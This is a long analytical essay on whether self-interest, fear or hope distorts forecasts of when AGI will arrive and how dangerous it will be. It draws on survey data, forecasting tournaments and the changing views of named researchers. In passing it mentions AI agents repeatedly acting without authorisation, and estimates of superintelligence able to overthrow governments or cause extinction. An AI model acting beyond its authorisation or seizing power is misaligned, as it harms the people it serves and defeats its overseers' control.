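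Kumar and colleagues say that a person's motive for making an argument doesn't refute it, and that threatened professionals may understand the damage better than anyone. They also cite the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. Taxi drivers had a motive to disparage Uber, but they also knew a lot about transporting passengers.

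The essay is mostly about whether AI is useful, clean and fairly made, with little about when AGI will arrive. It also treats mass unemployment and even human extinction as worries that deserve attention. So it doesn't show that threatened professionals have longer timelines. Someone who fears for their job might take comfort in believing AI will never be good enough to do it, or might exaggerate AI's power to win support for a ban.

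Researchers could test whether self-interest biases forecasts by asking translators and chemists to predict what AI will be able to do in both fields a year later. Translators know translation best, so they should make smaller errors about it than chemists do. If self-interest also biases their forecasts, they should tend to underestimate AI's progress in translation but not in chemistry.

Louis Rosenberg, who runs Unanimous AI (and is not the Rosenberg who studied the debate between sceptics and the concerned), makes a similar charge against society as a whole. In his essay "The rise of AI denialism", he argues that people fear losing their "cognitive supremacy" to machines and have entered denial, the first stage of grief. This is close to the explanation Turing gave in 1950. Rosenberg's examples of denial include the claims that AI output is "slop", that AI scaling has hit a wall and that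 the era of rapid advances is ending.

In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, Richard Stevens objects that Rosenberg's essay names nobody who holds these views. He also thinks Rosenberg confuses denial, a common reaction to something frightening, with denialism, the rejection of established facts. He argues that critics of AI mostly dispute matters that aren't established, and that calling them denialists prejudices readers against them without answering what they say.

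Stevens is right about the label, although some of the disputed claims were forecasts that have proved wrong. AI kept advancing quickly in 2026, so people who said that rapid progress was over were mistaken, but their mistake doesn't show that they were grieving. Both writers also have interests. Rosenberg runs an AI company, and Stevens is a fellow of a Discovery Institute centre that defends human exceptionalism. If interests were enough to discredit an argument, readers would have to ignore both writers.

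### Money for short timelines, and for long ones

People who raise money for an ambitious project do better if they say it will succeed soon. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted a simulated human brain within ten years, and the European Union later supported his Human Brain Project, at a planned cost of about a billion euros. Nobody had simulated a human brain by 2019. Japan's government spent about $400 million on its Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and was supposed to produce intelligent machines. Some critics of short timelines think the same incentive distorts AI forecasts today. They also say that people in the field protect their optimism by telling critics to propose an alternative or keep quiet.

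But AI researchers also have reasons to give late dates. Many remember or have heard about the "AI winters", periods when funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much. A researcher who says that AGI is far off but that narrower systems will transform industry can attract money without answering awkward questions about superintelligence. In the late 2010s Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three of the most prominent people in the field, all said publicly that AGI was a long way off, so researchers apparently didn't need to predict short timelines to get ahead.

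*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes another reason for reticence. Some people have suggested that the field should avoid publicly discussing AI risks, and the capabilities that would create them, because such talk could lose researchers their funding and lead to regulation. A researcher who took this advice would play down both feasibility and danger. If many did so while others spoke freely, public judgments of feasibility and danger would be positively correlated, even if people's private judgments of the two were unrelated.

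The advice concerns what researchers say, so they could follow it without deceiving themselves. An experimenter could separate the two effects by telling a random half of a group of researchers that their forecasts will appear under their names and promising the rest anonymity. If the signed forecasts gave later dates, fear for the field's reputation would be affecting what people say. The anonymous forecasts might still reflect motivated reasoning, because researchers who have repeated a cautious date for years may have come to believe it.

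The argument that financial interests lead people to forecast shorter timelines also looks weaker now than it did in 2019. In a survey that year, 73% of technology executives said that AGI would arrive within ten years, and critics cited this as evidence that hype had badly distorted opinion. The forecast runs until 2029 and may still prove wrong, but it no longer looks absurd, and critics had little evidence that it came from hype beyond how absurd it seemed.

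### Salaries in safety and in industry

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has paid Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year and Soares about $235,000. Some people argue that this money would stop if they announced that AI was unlikely to kill everyone. People usually make this argument in reply to a similar charge against MIRI's critics. For example, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up working to make AI more capable, have argued publicly against MIRI's views and could become extremely rich if their company succeeds.

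The size of a salary doesn't show how much a person has riding on an opinion. The important figure is how much they would lose by changing their mind:

*financial stake in a view = income if the person keeps the view − income if the person gives it up*

Someone who earns $250,000 at a safety organisation and could earn $400,000 at an AI company has a stake of −$150,000, meaning that their opinion costs them money. Soares was an engineer at Google and Microsoft before he joined MIRI, so he could presumably earn at least as much elsewhere. Yudkowsky's alternatives are harder to guess. A founder of Mechanize has much more to lose from a change of mind, but only if it would make them leave, since they could come to fear AI and still keep their shares.

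Yudkowsky says a donor once gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he would have enough savings to change his mind freely, and that he has already changed MIRI's mission sharply twice. Matthew Barnett, a founder of Mechanize, says he argued publicly against the case for AI risk from at least 2023, well before he planned to start the company. He thinks money influences such opinions far less than friends and colleagues do.

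If Barnett's account is right, his opinions led to the job. This kind of selection effect could explain much of the difference between what safety researchers and company employees say. But motivated reasoning could still follow. A person who has spent years defending a position in public has a reason to keep believing it even if doing so costs them money, because giving it up would mean admitting that the years were wasted. This applies at least as well to Yudkowsky as to Barnett.

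Surveys that compare the professions, such as Field's, can't separate the effects of a job from the reasons people took it. It would be better to compare applicants who only just get into safety fellowships or AI companies with those who only just miss out. These programs and companies often rank their applicants, and the two groups should be very similar. Researchers could record both groups' timelines and estimates of conditional risk when they apply and again three years later. If the successful applicants to safety fellowships had become more worried than the unsuccessful ones, the job would be the likely cause.

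Even then, the job might have changed the successful applicants' forecasts by teaching them something. Safety researchers read more about alignment, and engineers at AI companies see how systems behave before the public does. To separate knowledge from interest, researchers could check whether the successful applicants also became more accurate on questions that can be settled within a year or two.

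### Danger as advertising, and danger avoided

A company that says its product might destroy the world also implies that the product is powerful. AI risk campaigners often hear that the warnings are a way to promote AI companies and make money. Universities and research institutes can face the same charge, because governments will pay them to explain a technology with great opportunities and great risks.

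This charge does not easily explain warnings from people who have nothing to sell. It also contradicts the worry that *AI Risk Skepticism* describes, which is that talk of danger frightens away funding. Both could be true if investors like to hear that a system is dangerously powerful while legislators respond by restricting it. But anyone who makes the charge should say which audience a company is addressing and predict when it will issue its warnings. If the warnings are advertisements, they should become more frequent before the company raises money. Sincere warnings should also appear in private messages, including ones the company would prefer investors not to read.

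Critics who say executives exaggerate AI's dangers usually accuse them of dishonesty. But an executive who knowingly exaggerates a danger may still reason soundly about it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that executives may instead come to believe their own publicity. Their private estimates would then be distorted too, so comparing those with their public statements wouldn't reveal the problem.

Some people make the opposite charge, that researchers avoid thinking about AI risk because it is too unsettling. It appears in *Why They Disagree*, which used language models to extract guests' arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The models grouped six pessimistic arguments about existential risk, from six speakers, under complacency and denial. The combined version is that people don't viscerally grasp the danger, and that researchers and institutions respond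 to unsettling risks with motivated thinking, self-censorship or denial.

That is an accusation by podcast guests, not a finding about researchers. *Why They Disagree* explicitly makes no claims about why speakers argue as they do. The grouping also combines several ideas, so some of the six may have complained only that people are complacent, and complacency doesn't require a motive. People who have never seen an AI catastrophe may not worry about one simply because nothing has drawn their attention to it.

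Guests on the other side also made accusations. One attributed talk of existential risk to the status anxiety of men used to being the cleverest person in the room, and another compared such talk to a religion. Four said that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions or distracts from more concrete problems, and their combined argument includes the claim that people can use this fear to control regulation.

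One result in the study bears on motive. About 40% of the underlying disagreements between optimists and pessimists about existential risk concerned causes and effects, and another 26% were forecasts. Only 19% were about present facts, although facts made up nearly 39% of the premises in their arguments. So they disagreed mostly about things nobody can yet check. Motivated reasoners would have the most freedom there, but people who were only trying to be accurate would also disagree most about what they couldn't check.

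### AI within the forecaster's lifetime

One accusation is precise enough that researchers have tested it on historical data. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed that people tend to predict that wonderful technologies will arrive at the last moment they could still expect to be alive. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Supposedly, people do this because they want to escape death, and a sufficiently advanced AI might cure ageing or let them copy their minds into computers.

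AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts that Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to transfer their minds to computers, and compared each predicted date with the year the person who made it would turn seventy. The dates reportedly matched in every case. Kelly heard about this from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the original data.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. They used a database of 257 statements about AI's future, going back to the 1950s, which researchers at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) had compiled from the literature. Of these, 95 could be read as giving a date. Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint if the author gave a range and the year of 50% probability if the author gave one. For 55 predictions, he and Kaj Sotala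 could also estimate how long the author was likely to live. They then calculated:

*gap = predicted year of AI − year of the author's expected death*

A gap of zero would fit the law perfectly. Only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%) had a gap within five years of zero, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the law was false.

A share of 22% means little unless it is compared with what chance would produce. Armstrong's earlier post *AI timeline predictions* describes a smaller version of the test, in which Sotala retained 37 predictions and 6 of them fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Another 10 fell 6 to 15 years before or after it, a span nearly twice as long. Predictions were therefore about as common per year just outside the five-year window as inside it, and did not cluster around the predictor's expected death.

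The median of the 37 gaps was only two years, which fits the law but could easily result from the forecasters' ages. A 55-year-old who expects to live to 80 has 25 years left. If that person thinks AI is 25 years away, as forecasters of all ages often do, the predicted date will match their expected death even if they never thought about death. Maes may have seen a coincidence like this.

Testing whether mortality affects forecasts requires comparing people of different ages. If the law holds, a 70-year-old should expect AI much sooner than a 40-year-old. AI Impacts checked this in an edited version of the same database and found a correlation of −0.017 between a person's age and the number of years until they expected AI. This is practically zero, with older people expecting AI very slightly sooner.

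This is decent evidence against a strong effect. Suppose forecasters' ages have a standard deviation of 12 years and their forecasts one of 30 years. If some of them move their date one year closer for every year they age, and the rest ignore their age, then:

*correlation = −(share who adjust their date) × 12 ÷ 30*

The correlation would be −0.4 if everyone adjusted their forecast to fit their own lifespan and −0.1 if a quarter of forecasters did. If AI Impacts had ages for about 55 predictions, as Armstrong and Sotala did, the 95% interval around its result would run from about −0.28 to 0.25. That would rule out everyone adjusting their forecast this way, but not a quarter of forecasters doing so.

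The test could also miss other kinds of wishful thinking. Someone who wants to see AI would get their wish whether it arrived one year or thirty years before their death, so there is no reason for hopeful predictions to cluster near the end of life. A more natural prediction is that wishful thinking makes people more likely to expect AI within their lifetime. Among 46 people's earliest predictions, Sotala found that 19 put AI before the predictor's expected death and 27 put it afterwards. To see whether 19 is unusually many, a researcher could randomly reassign the predictors' remaining lifespans thousands of times and count how many predictions fell within them each time. Armstrong and Sotala's paper doesn't include such a comparison.

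The test also depends on whose predictions are in the database. In the early decades of computing, many people said that AI was impossible. *AI timeline predictions* notes that they don't appear among the timelines because they gave no date. The test would therefore miss anyone who declared thinking machines impossible out of dread, as Turing suspected many intellectuals did. People who thought AI was near may also have been more eager to publish a date.

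AI Impacts adds that human-level AI wouldn't necessarily save anybody from death. The hope of avoiding death should be a stronger motive in predictions about copying minds into computers, which Maes studied, or about a singularity, a period of extremely rapid technological change. The law could therefore hold for those predictions even if it doesn't hold for AGI.

Newer forecasts wouldn't help much in testing whether hope affects people's predictions. The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median date of 2033, and most healthy people under 70 can expect to be alive then. Forecasters who think AI is that close will place it within their own lifetimes whether they are hopeful or indifferent.

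### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that experts predict AI in 15 to 25 years because that is soon enough to make their work seem important, and late enough that nobody can prove them wrong before they retire. In the database, 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert (39%).

This seemed to count against the career motive, because a journalist has no career in AI to protect. It also seemed to show that experts knew no more about the subject than amateurs, and the paper became well known for that conclusion.

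The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the public version of the database never divided people into these groups. Armstrong and Sotala apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was reached and marked the predictions that rested only on expert authority. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeated the finding.

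Armstrong contributed a new breakdown to Grace's post, using four groups that AI Impacts had defined:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The corrected figures reverse the earlier conclusion, though the groups are small and Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. AGI researchers and futurists, who gain most from public interest in AGI, predicted AI in 10 to 25 years about half the time, while people outside the field rarely did. The career motive is again a possible explanation for the difference.

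AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that the median AGI researcher in the database was about two decades more optimistic than the median AI researcher outside AGI. Motivated reasoning is one of several possible explanations. People who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it, so some such difference would exist even if no one's job affected their opinions. AGI researchers may also know more about AGI, or they may be subject to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take.

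AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* tried to distinguish these explanations by the shape of the forecasts. The planning fallacy might shrink every estimate by the same proportion, such as half. Selection would make AGI researchers look like the most optimistic portion of AI researchers, while expertise might produce a narrower range of dates. All of these explanations predicted similar graphs and roughly fitted the data. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts the gap between the two groups at about five years among their most optimistic members and at least about sixty years among their least optimistic. A proportional reduction would widen the gap in this way, but so would selection if it kept out people who forecast very late dates.

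### Who was wrong, and by how much

Once the outcome of a forecast is known, researchers can compare the forecaster's errors with their interests. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 existential risk tournament is one of the best sources for this comparison because participants recorded their probabilities before ChatGPT existed. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 169 participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The questions came from several fields, and superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall.

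Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, language models did much better than participants had expected on three benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts.

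These results are a rough check on whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried. The tournament's AI experts were much more worried about extinction from AI than its superforecasters. The two groups were equally accurate overall, so general skill at short-term forecasting gives no reason to prefer either estimate. On questions about AI, however, the superforecasters made larger errors. Sceptics of AI risk can't fairly cite the superforecasters' record as a reason to trust their low estimate without mentioning those errors.

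But the errors were about feasibility, and the dispute is largely about danger. A person can underestimate a system's score in mathematics and still be right that such systems will follow instructions. Learning that progress is faster than expected should raise a superforecaster's estimate of conditional risk only if they think less time to prepare means more danger.

Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) makes a broader comparison, scoring 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

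Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most people, but also underestimated it. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Such a large error from an optimistic forecaster suggests that someone could easily guess far too low without wanting AI to fail.

The leaders, who need investors and customers, overestimated progress, as their interests would predict. But they overestimated it only slightly, and the groups with much less money at stake made larger errors. Kumar and colleagues are right that an executive's forecast deserves some discount, but over these 18 months, a reader who discounted such forecasts heavily would have been less accurate than one who took them at face value.

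### Why errors in the expected direction prove little

It is easy to give every group in Todd's comparison a motive. It is about as easy to explain their errors without one:

| Group | Error | A motive that would fit | An explanation without motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Much too low | Workers would like AI to be useless | Most people don't follow AI closely |
| Superforecasters | Much too low | They want to keep a reputation for cool judgment | Past trends had served them well on other subjects |
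| AI experts | Too low | They fear another AI winter | They remember earlier predictions that failed |
| Company leaders | Slightly too high | They need investment | Optimists are more likely to start companies |

The superforecasters' explanation in the last column is especially plausible. They became superforecasters partly by relying on base rates, or how often or how fast similar things have happened before. Suppose a benchmark score has been rising by 5 points a year, and then a new training method makes it rise by 20 a year. A forecast that extends the old trend for three years will be 45 points too low. The mistake comes from a sound habit, since in most fields the old trend would have been the better guide.

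Caution has a similar effect. A forecaster who isn't sure how quickly AI will improve should spread their probability over many outcomes, which leaves little for the fastest ones. If they give an extremely fast outcome a 10% chance and it happens, they will look badly wrong, even though events with that probability should happen one time in ten. Only a long series of such surprises would show that the forecaster was too cautious.

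One development can settle many AI forecasting questions at once, so a series of them provides fewer independent tests than its length suggests. When models learned to reason through problems at length, their scores rose on several benchmarks together, and everybody who had doubted such progress was wrong on all of them. If AI had stalled in 2025, the company leaders' forecasts would have been far too high and the superforecasters would have looked wise, even though everyone's motives would have been the same. Todd's ranking therefore partly reflects which groups happened to expect fast progress before a period of fast progress.

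Ignorance can explain errors in either direction. According to research that Armstrong and Sotala review, quick feedback is one of the most important conditions for experts to judge well. Forecasters of AGI have had none, since nobody had built it when they made their predictions, so they would make large mistakes even if they were completely disinterested. Company leaders have an advantage in forecasting the near future, because they know about unreleased systems and can influence how fast their companies grow.

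Bayes' rule shows how little an error in the expected direction should count for. Suppose that if company leaders' interests distort their forecasts, there is an 80% chance that they will turn out too high. If interests have no effect, there might still be a 70% chance, because optimists start companies. Then:

*80% ÷ 70% = 1.14*

A reader who thought distortion was 50% likely should now think it 53% likely. The error would be stronger evidence of distortion if an undistorted forecaster were unlikely to make it.

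To get better evidence, a researcher could compare the errors that people make when they have a stake in the answer with the errors they make when they don't. Counting errors as positive when a forecast is too high:

*effect of the stake = (insiders' error on AI − insiders' error on other technologies) − (outsiders' error on AI − outsiders' error on other technologies)*

If AI executives' forecasts were 6 points too high about AI and 5 points too high about batteries, while academics' were 10 points too low about AI and 11 points too low about batteries, the effect would be (6 − 5) − (−10 + 11), or zero. The executives would be optimistic about technology in general, and their shares in AI companies would add nothing to their error. If the executives were instead 8 points too low about batteries and the other errors stayed the same, the effect would be 13 points, and their interests would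 be a much more likely cause of their optimism about AI.

The executives would also know more about AI than about batteries, so the two sets of questions would have to be about equally difficult for them. One solution is to ask executives at rival AI companies whose models will lead a public ranking in six months. They know roughly as much about AI as each other, but each wants their own company to win. If two of them each pick their own company, at least one is wrong. If executives tended to pick their own companies across many such pairs, it would be hard to attribute this to base rates or a lack of expertise, though private knowledge of their own unreleased models could still explain some of it.

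## People who changed their minds as capabilities arrived

Suppose someone disbelieved in powerful AI partly to avoid being afraid of it. When a system plainly does what they said it couldn't, disbelief no longer protects them from that fear, so we would expect them to either become afraid or find a new reason to be calm. One way to test this is to compare what the same person said before and after a capability arrived.

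If someone becomes afraid after changing their mind, that alone is weak evidence that their earlier disbelief was protecting them from fear. A person with no wishes in the matter would also worry more on learning that AI was closer, because there would be less time to prepare. It is more suspicious if the person switches to a new reason for calm, but someone who gave that reason years earlier, alongside their doubts about feasibility, hasn't switched.

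### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter

When he left Google in May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but no longer did. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". Obsolete notes that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were the lead signatories of that month's statement on extinction risk, which Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also signed.

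Hinton was already pessimistic about AI in 2015, though people often describe him as an inventor who discovered the danger late. The *New Yorker* reported a conversation at the Royal Society in which he said he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070", and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. He added that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Nick Bostrom asked why he carried on with the research, Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. He probably thought all along that human-level AI would be very risky if it arrived, and in 2023 he mainly changed his estimate of when it would. He had not needed to deny the danger, though expecting it to be distant may have made it easier to live with.

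In later statements quoted in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), Hinton gave a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and also said in April 2024 that he thought the existential risk was more than 50%. He has explained that his lower public figures allow for colleagues who are less worried, while the higher one is his own impression, so the difference needn't reflect a change of mind.

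Bengio has described his own change of mind in much more detail. In a January 2016 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, he complained that some people were grossly overestimating AI's progress. In the August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalled thinking that human-level AI was "plausible but decades to centuries away". After ChatGPT and GPT-4, he changed his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

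Bengio's essay is a rare first-person account of how motives can affect a researcher's view of AI risk. In 2019 he read a draft of Stuart Russell's book about keeping control of advanced AI. He understood the arguments but had not "fully digested" what they meant for him and his career. He continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" on misuse and catastrophe. He now thinks that people want to see themselves as good and find it painful to consider that their work might be destructive, so they brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments.

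Bengio says he looked away from the danger of AI. He says he thought human-level AI was far off because the systems in his laboratory were hopeless compared with people, and he doesn't say that fear influenced that estimate. But the long timeline was also one of the arguments he used to dismiss the risk, and he had little incentive to question it while it let him enjoy his work, so motive may have helped sustain a belief he had formed for other reasons.

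He also describes how his belief changed. He first looked for ChatGPT's failures, and those he found suggested to him that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. A person determined to stay sceptical could have stopped there. But within a month or two ChatGPT had impressed him, and GPT-4 reasoned even better, apparently without any fundamentally new design. Bengio had also spent over two years on his own method for improving reasoning in neural networks, which gave him a second reason to think the missing piece might be close.

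He also found Hinton's argument about digital hardware persuasive. Computers can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people can (speech carries about 39 bits a second), so a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would quickly surpass us. Someone who accepts this premise will expect superhuman AI to arrive soon after human-level AI and to be harder to control.

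According to Time, Bengio's reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral", and he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". By 2023 he was worried despite wanting not to be, which is good evidence against wishful thinking in his later view, although he says that biases probably still affect it.

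His account of 2019 deserves more caution. He wrote it four years later, when he regarded his old view as a mistake and wanted colleagues to examine theirs. He may have weighed Russell's argument in 2019, found it too speculative, and only later remembered this as looking away. His recollection is still stronger evidence than an opponent's accusation, because it doesn't flatter him.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, comes closer than either of them to Turing's "Heads in the Sand" objector. In a 2018 article on the shallowness of Google Translate, he wrote that machines could in principle think someday, but that this would cause a "soul-shattering upheaval" in his mental life. The idea of machines replacing human translators frightened and revolted him. In June 2022 he published a set of absurd questions that had tricked GPT-3 and called its answers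 clueless. A year later he said in a podcast interview that his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon far surpass humanity. He said he had always thought human-level AI was possible, but "so far away, I wasn't worried about it".

That last remark suggests that Hofstadter took comfort in believing thinking machines were far off, but the belief didn't spare him much fear. Melanie Mitchell, a former student of his, describes a 2014 meeting at Google where he told the company's engineers that he was terrified by what they were doing. He had dreaded thinking machines for years and still changed his forecast within about a year of seeing better systems. His dread might have delayed the change, but so might GPT-3's answers, which really were bad.

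In 2014 Hofstadter mainly feared that shallow methods might reproduce music and humour, and so make the human mind look trivial. Someone can have that fear and still put the probability of extinction at zero. By 2023 he also feared that machines might eclipse us.

### Changes of mind in 2026

Three years later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast twice, in opposite directions. In June 2025 he argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) that AGI was not imminent because models can't keep learning from experience as a person does. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for producing his podcast, and the disappointing results had lengthened his timeline. The following month, on the Limitless Podcast, he suggested a 60% chance of AGI by 2040.

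In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. Progress in mathematics moved him most. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and have since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He reasons that AI research resembles the mathematics that models are good at, because researchers can measure whether an idea has worked.

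Patel kept the old objection. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days later, he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". But he now thinks AI that is narrowly good at AI research could remove its own remaining weaknesses. He has revised his forecasts in both directions as the evidence changed, and he can say which part of his argument changed, so there is little reason to attribute the revisions to motive.

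Patel's remarks about danger are less definite. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Patel writes that both guests think the situation is "crazy enough" to need a sensible plan, and that antagonising China is a mistake if superintelligence will require a global treaty. He also suggests that whether AI is likely to kill everyone depends heavily on timelines. Anyone who believes that should worry more when their own timeline shortens, but Patel doesn't give his probability of catastrophe in these remarks, either before or after he changed his mind.

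In October 2023, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a 15% chance that AI able to build a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures all of a star's energy) would exist by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

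Christiano's estimate of the danger if powerful AI is built seems to have hardly changed, even though the date he expects it has changed drastically. The same apparently happened with Hinton. In April 2023 Christiano gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gave a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. The two questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but on McAleese's assumption that each lost year adds a percentage point, the risk should have risen by more than ten points.

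Fernando Borretti, a blogger, changed the other judgment, about danger. *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026) describes the change. Automation had made people richer since 1790, so Borretti used to expect that there would still be demand for human work after AGI, and wasn't troubled by the prospect of living on a basic income if there wasn't. Then Borretti began to think about politics. A state that doesn't need people's labour has no economic reason to pay them, and workers who have nothing to withhold can't veto what it does. AGI's existence was a premise of both arguments, so this part of the change raised Borretti's estimate of the danger if AGI is built, without requiring a new view of whether it can be built.

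The historian Rutger Bregman changed his mind about both AI's feasibility and its danger, mainly by changing whom he trusted. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) says that for years he nodded along with critics who called AI a con. When he met young researchers who worked on the danger of rogue AI, he thought "what a waste of talent". Then he compared prediction records. An engineer had checked 26 predictions by the AI critic Ed Zitron and found 25 of them wrong, while Kokotajlo had correctly predicted in 2021 that AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own by 2026.

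Bregman's case is an example of the trusted-author explanation, and his judgments of feasibility and danger moved together, as it predicts. Checking forecasters' records is a sensible way to decide whom to trust. But the successes he cites are mostly about capabilities, and he also takes them as a reason to fear catastrophe. Kokotajlo could be excellent at predicting what AI will do on a benchmark or in a browser and still be wrong about whether it will release biological weapons in 2030. Bregman also compares one of the worst sceptics with one of the best worried forecasters, which makes the choice look easier than it is.

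Many of the changes of mind in November 2026 followed a report by the evaluation group METR on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that shorter timelines are right but argues that a lot of people were "fixing their failure to update previously", and that some were now overreacting. If so, the date someone announces a change of mind is a poor guide to when they had enough evidence for it. They may have delayed because they didn't want to believe the companies' earlier statements, or because they were reasonably waiting for an outsider to confirm them.

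### People who stayed calm

Like the other two researchers, Yann LeCun said in the late 2010s that AGI was a long way off, and he too later shortened his estimate. By October 2024 he was saying that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. That month he told the *Wall Street Journal* that warnings about an existential threat from AI were "complete B.S."

Before LeCun shortened his timeline, he already had a reason for calm that didn't depend on AI being far off. In a 2019 article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence, so machines would have it only if someone built it in. The argument may be wrong, since systems could acquire dangerous goals in training. But someone who already believed it could shorten his timeline without becoming frightened, so his calm need not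 be a defense against fear.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, collected the psychologist Steven Pinker's past doubts about AI in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). According to Alexander, Pinker thought further progress implausible in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would still fail at tasks such as adding one trophy to two. In 2023 he noted that models could not infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

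Models then did improve, and Pinker is still sceptical of doom. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) traces that scepticism to his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, which argued, among other things, that no law makes intelligent agents turn into ruthless conquerors. He therefore held this reason for calm, too, before his doubts about progress proved wrong. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he accepts that AI's dangers are real but suggests that talk of doom may be counterproductive.

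Staying calm after such errors can be perfectly coherent. Suppose a sceptic once gave superintelligence a 10% chance this century and put the conditional risk at 0.5%. If the sceptic now gives it a 60% chance:

*before: 10% × 0.5% = 0.05%*

*after: 60% × 0.5% = 0.3%*

The unconditional risk is six times higher, though still low. The sceptic should admit the increase and ask whether the mistake behind the first judgment also affects the second. In Pinker's case it might, because the argument behind his doubts about progress also supports his doubt that a superintelligence could outwit everybody. He argues that intelligence is a set of mechanisms good at some problems and not at others, and that knowledge of the world has to come from observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that nobody has shown why improvement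 should stop just short of human level.

Alexander, who chose the quotations, is an opponent, and three statements made between 2019 and 2023 are not a full record of anyone's beliefs. He and Pinker also disagree less than their letters suggest. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a commentary written in Rand's voice, observes that both consider AI dangerous and want it regulated but not banned.

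Pinker, quoted by Robbins, calls estimates like Alexander's "moods with decimal points". Alexander's figures give the joke some support. He put the chance of human extinction from AI at about one in three in March 2023 and at one in five in another essay, and Robbins gives his 2026 position as 25% to 30%. Meanwhile, he had helped write a scenario whose authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year. His estimate doesn't seem to depend mainly on the date.

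Other people are calm about AI and expect a great deal from it, but they can't serve as test cases because, without an earlier statement to compare, we can't tell how long they have held these views. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) predicts "the most magical age in human history" and says that everyone telling the story of doom is selling something. Messer co-founded an AI company, so the remark applies to him too. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan remains unconvinced by the doomers after a year in which AI agents repeatedly acted without authorisation.

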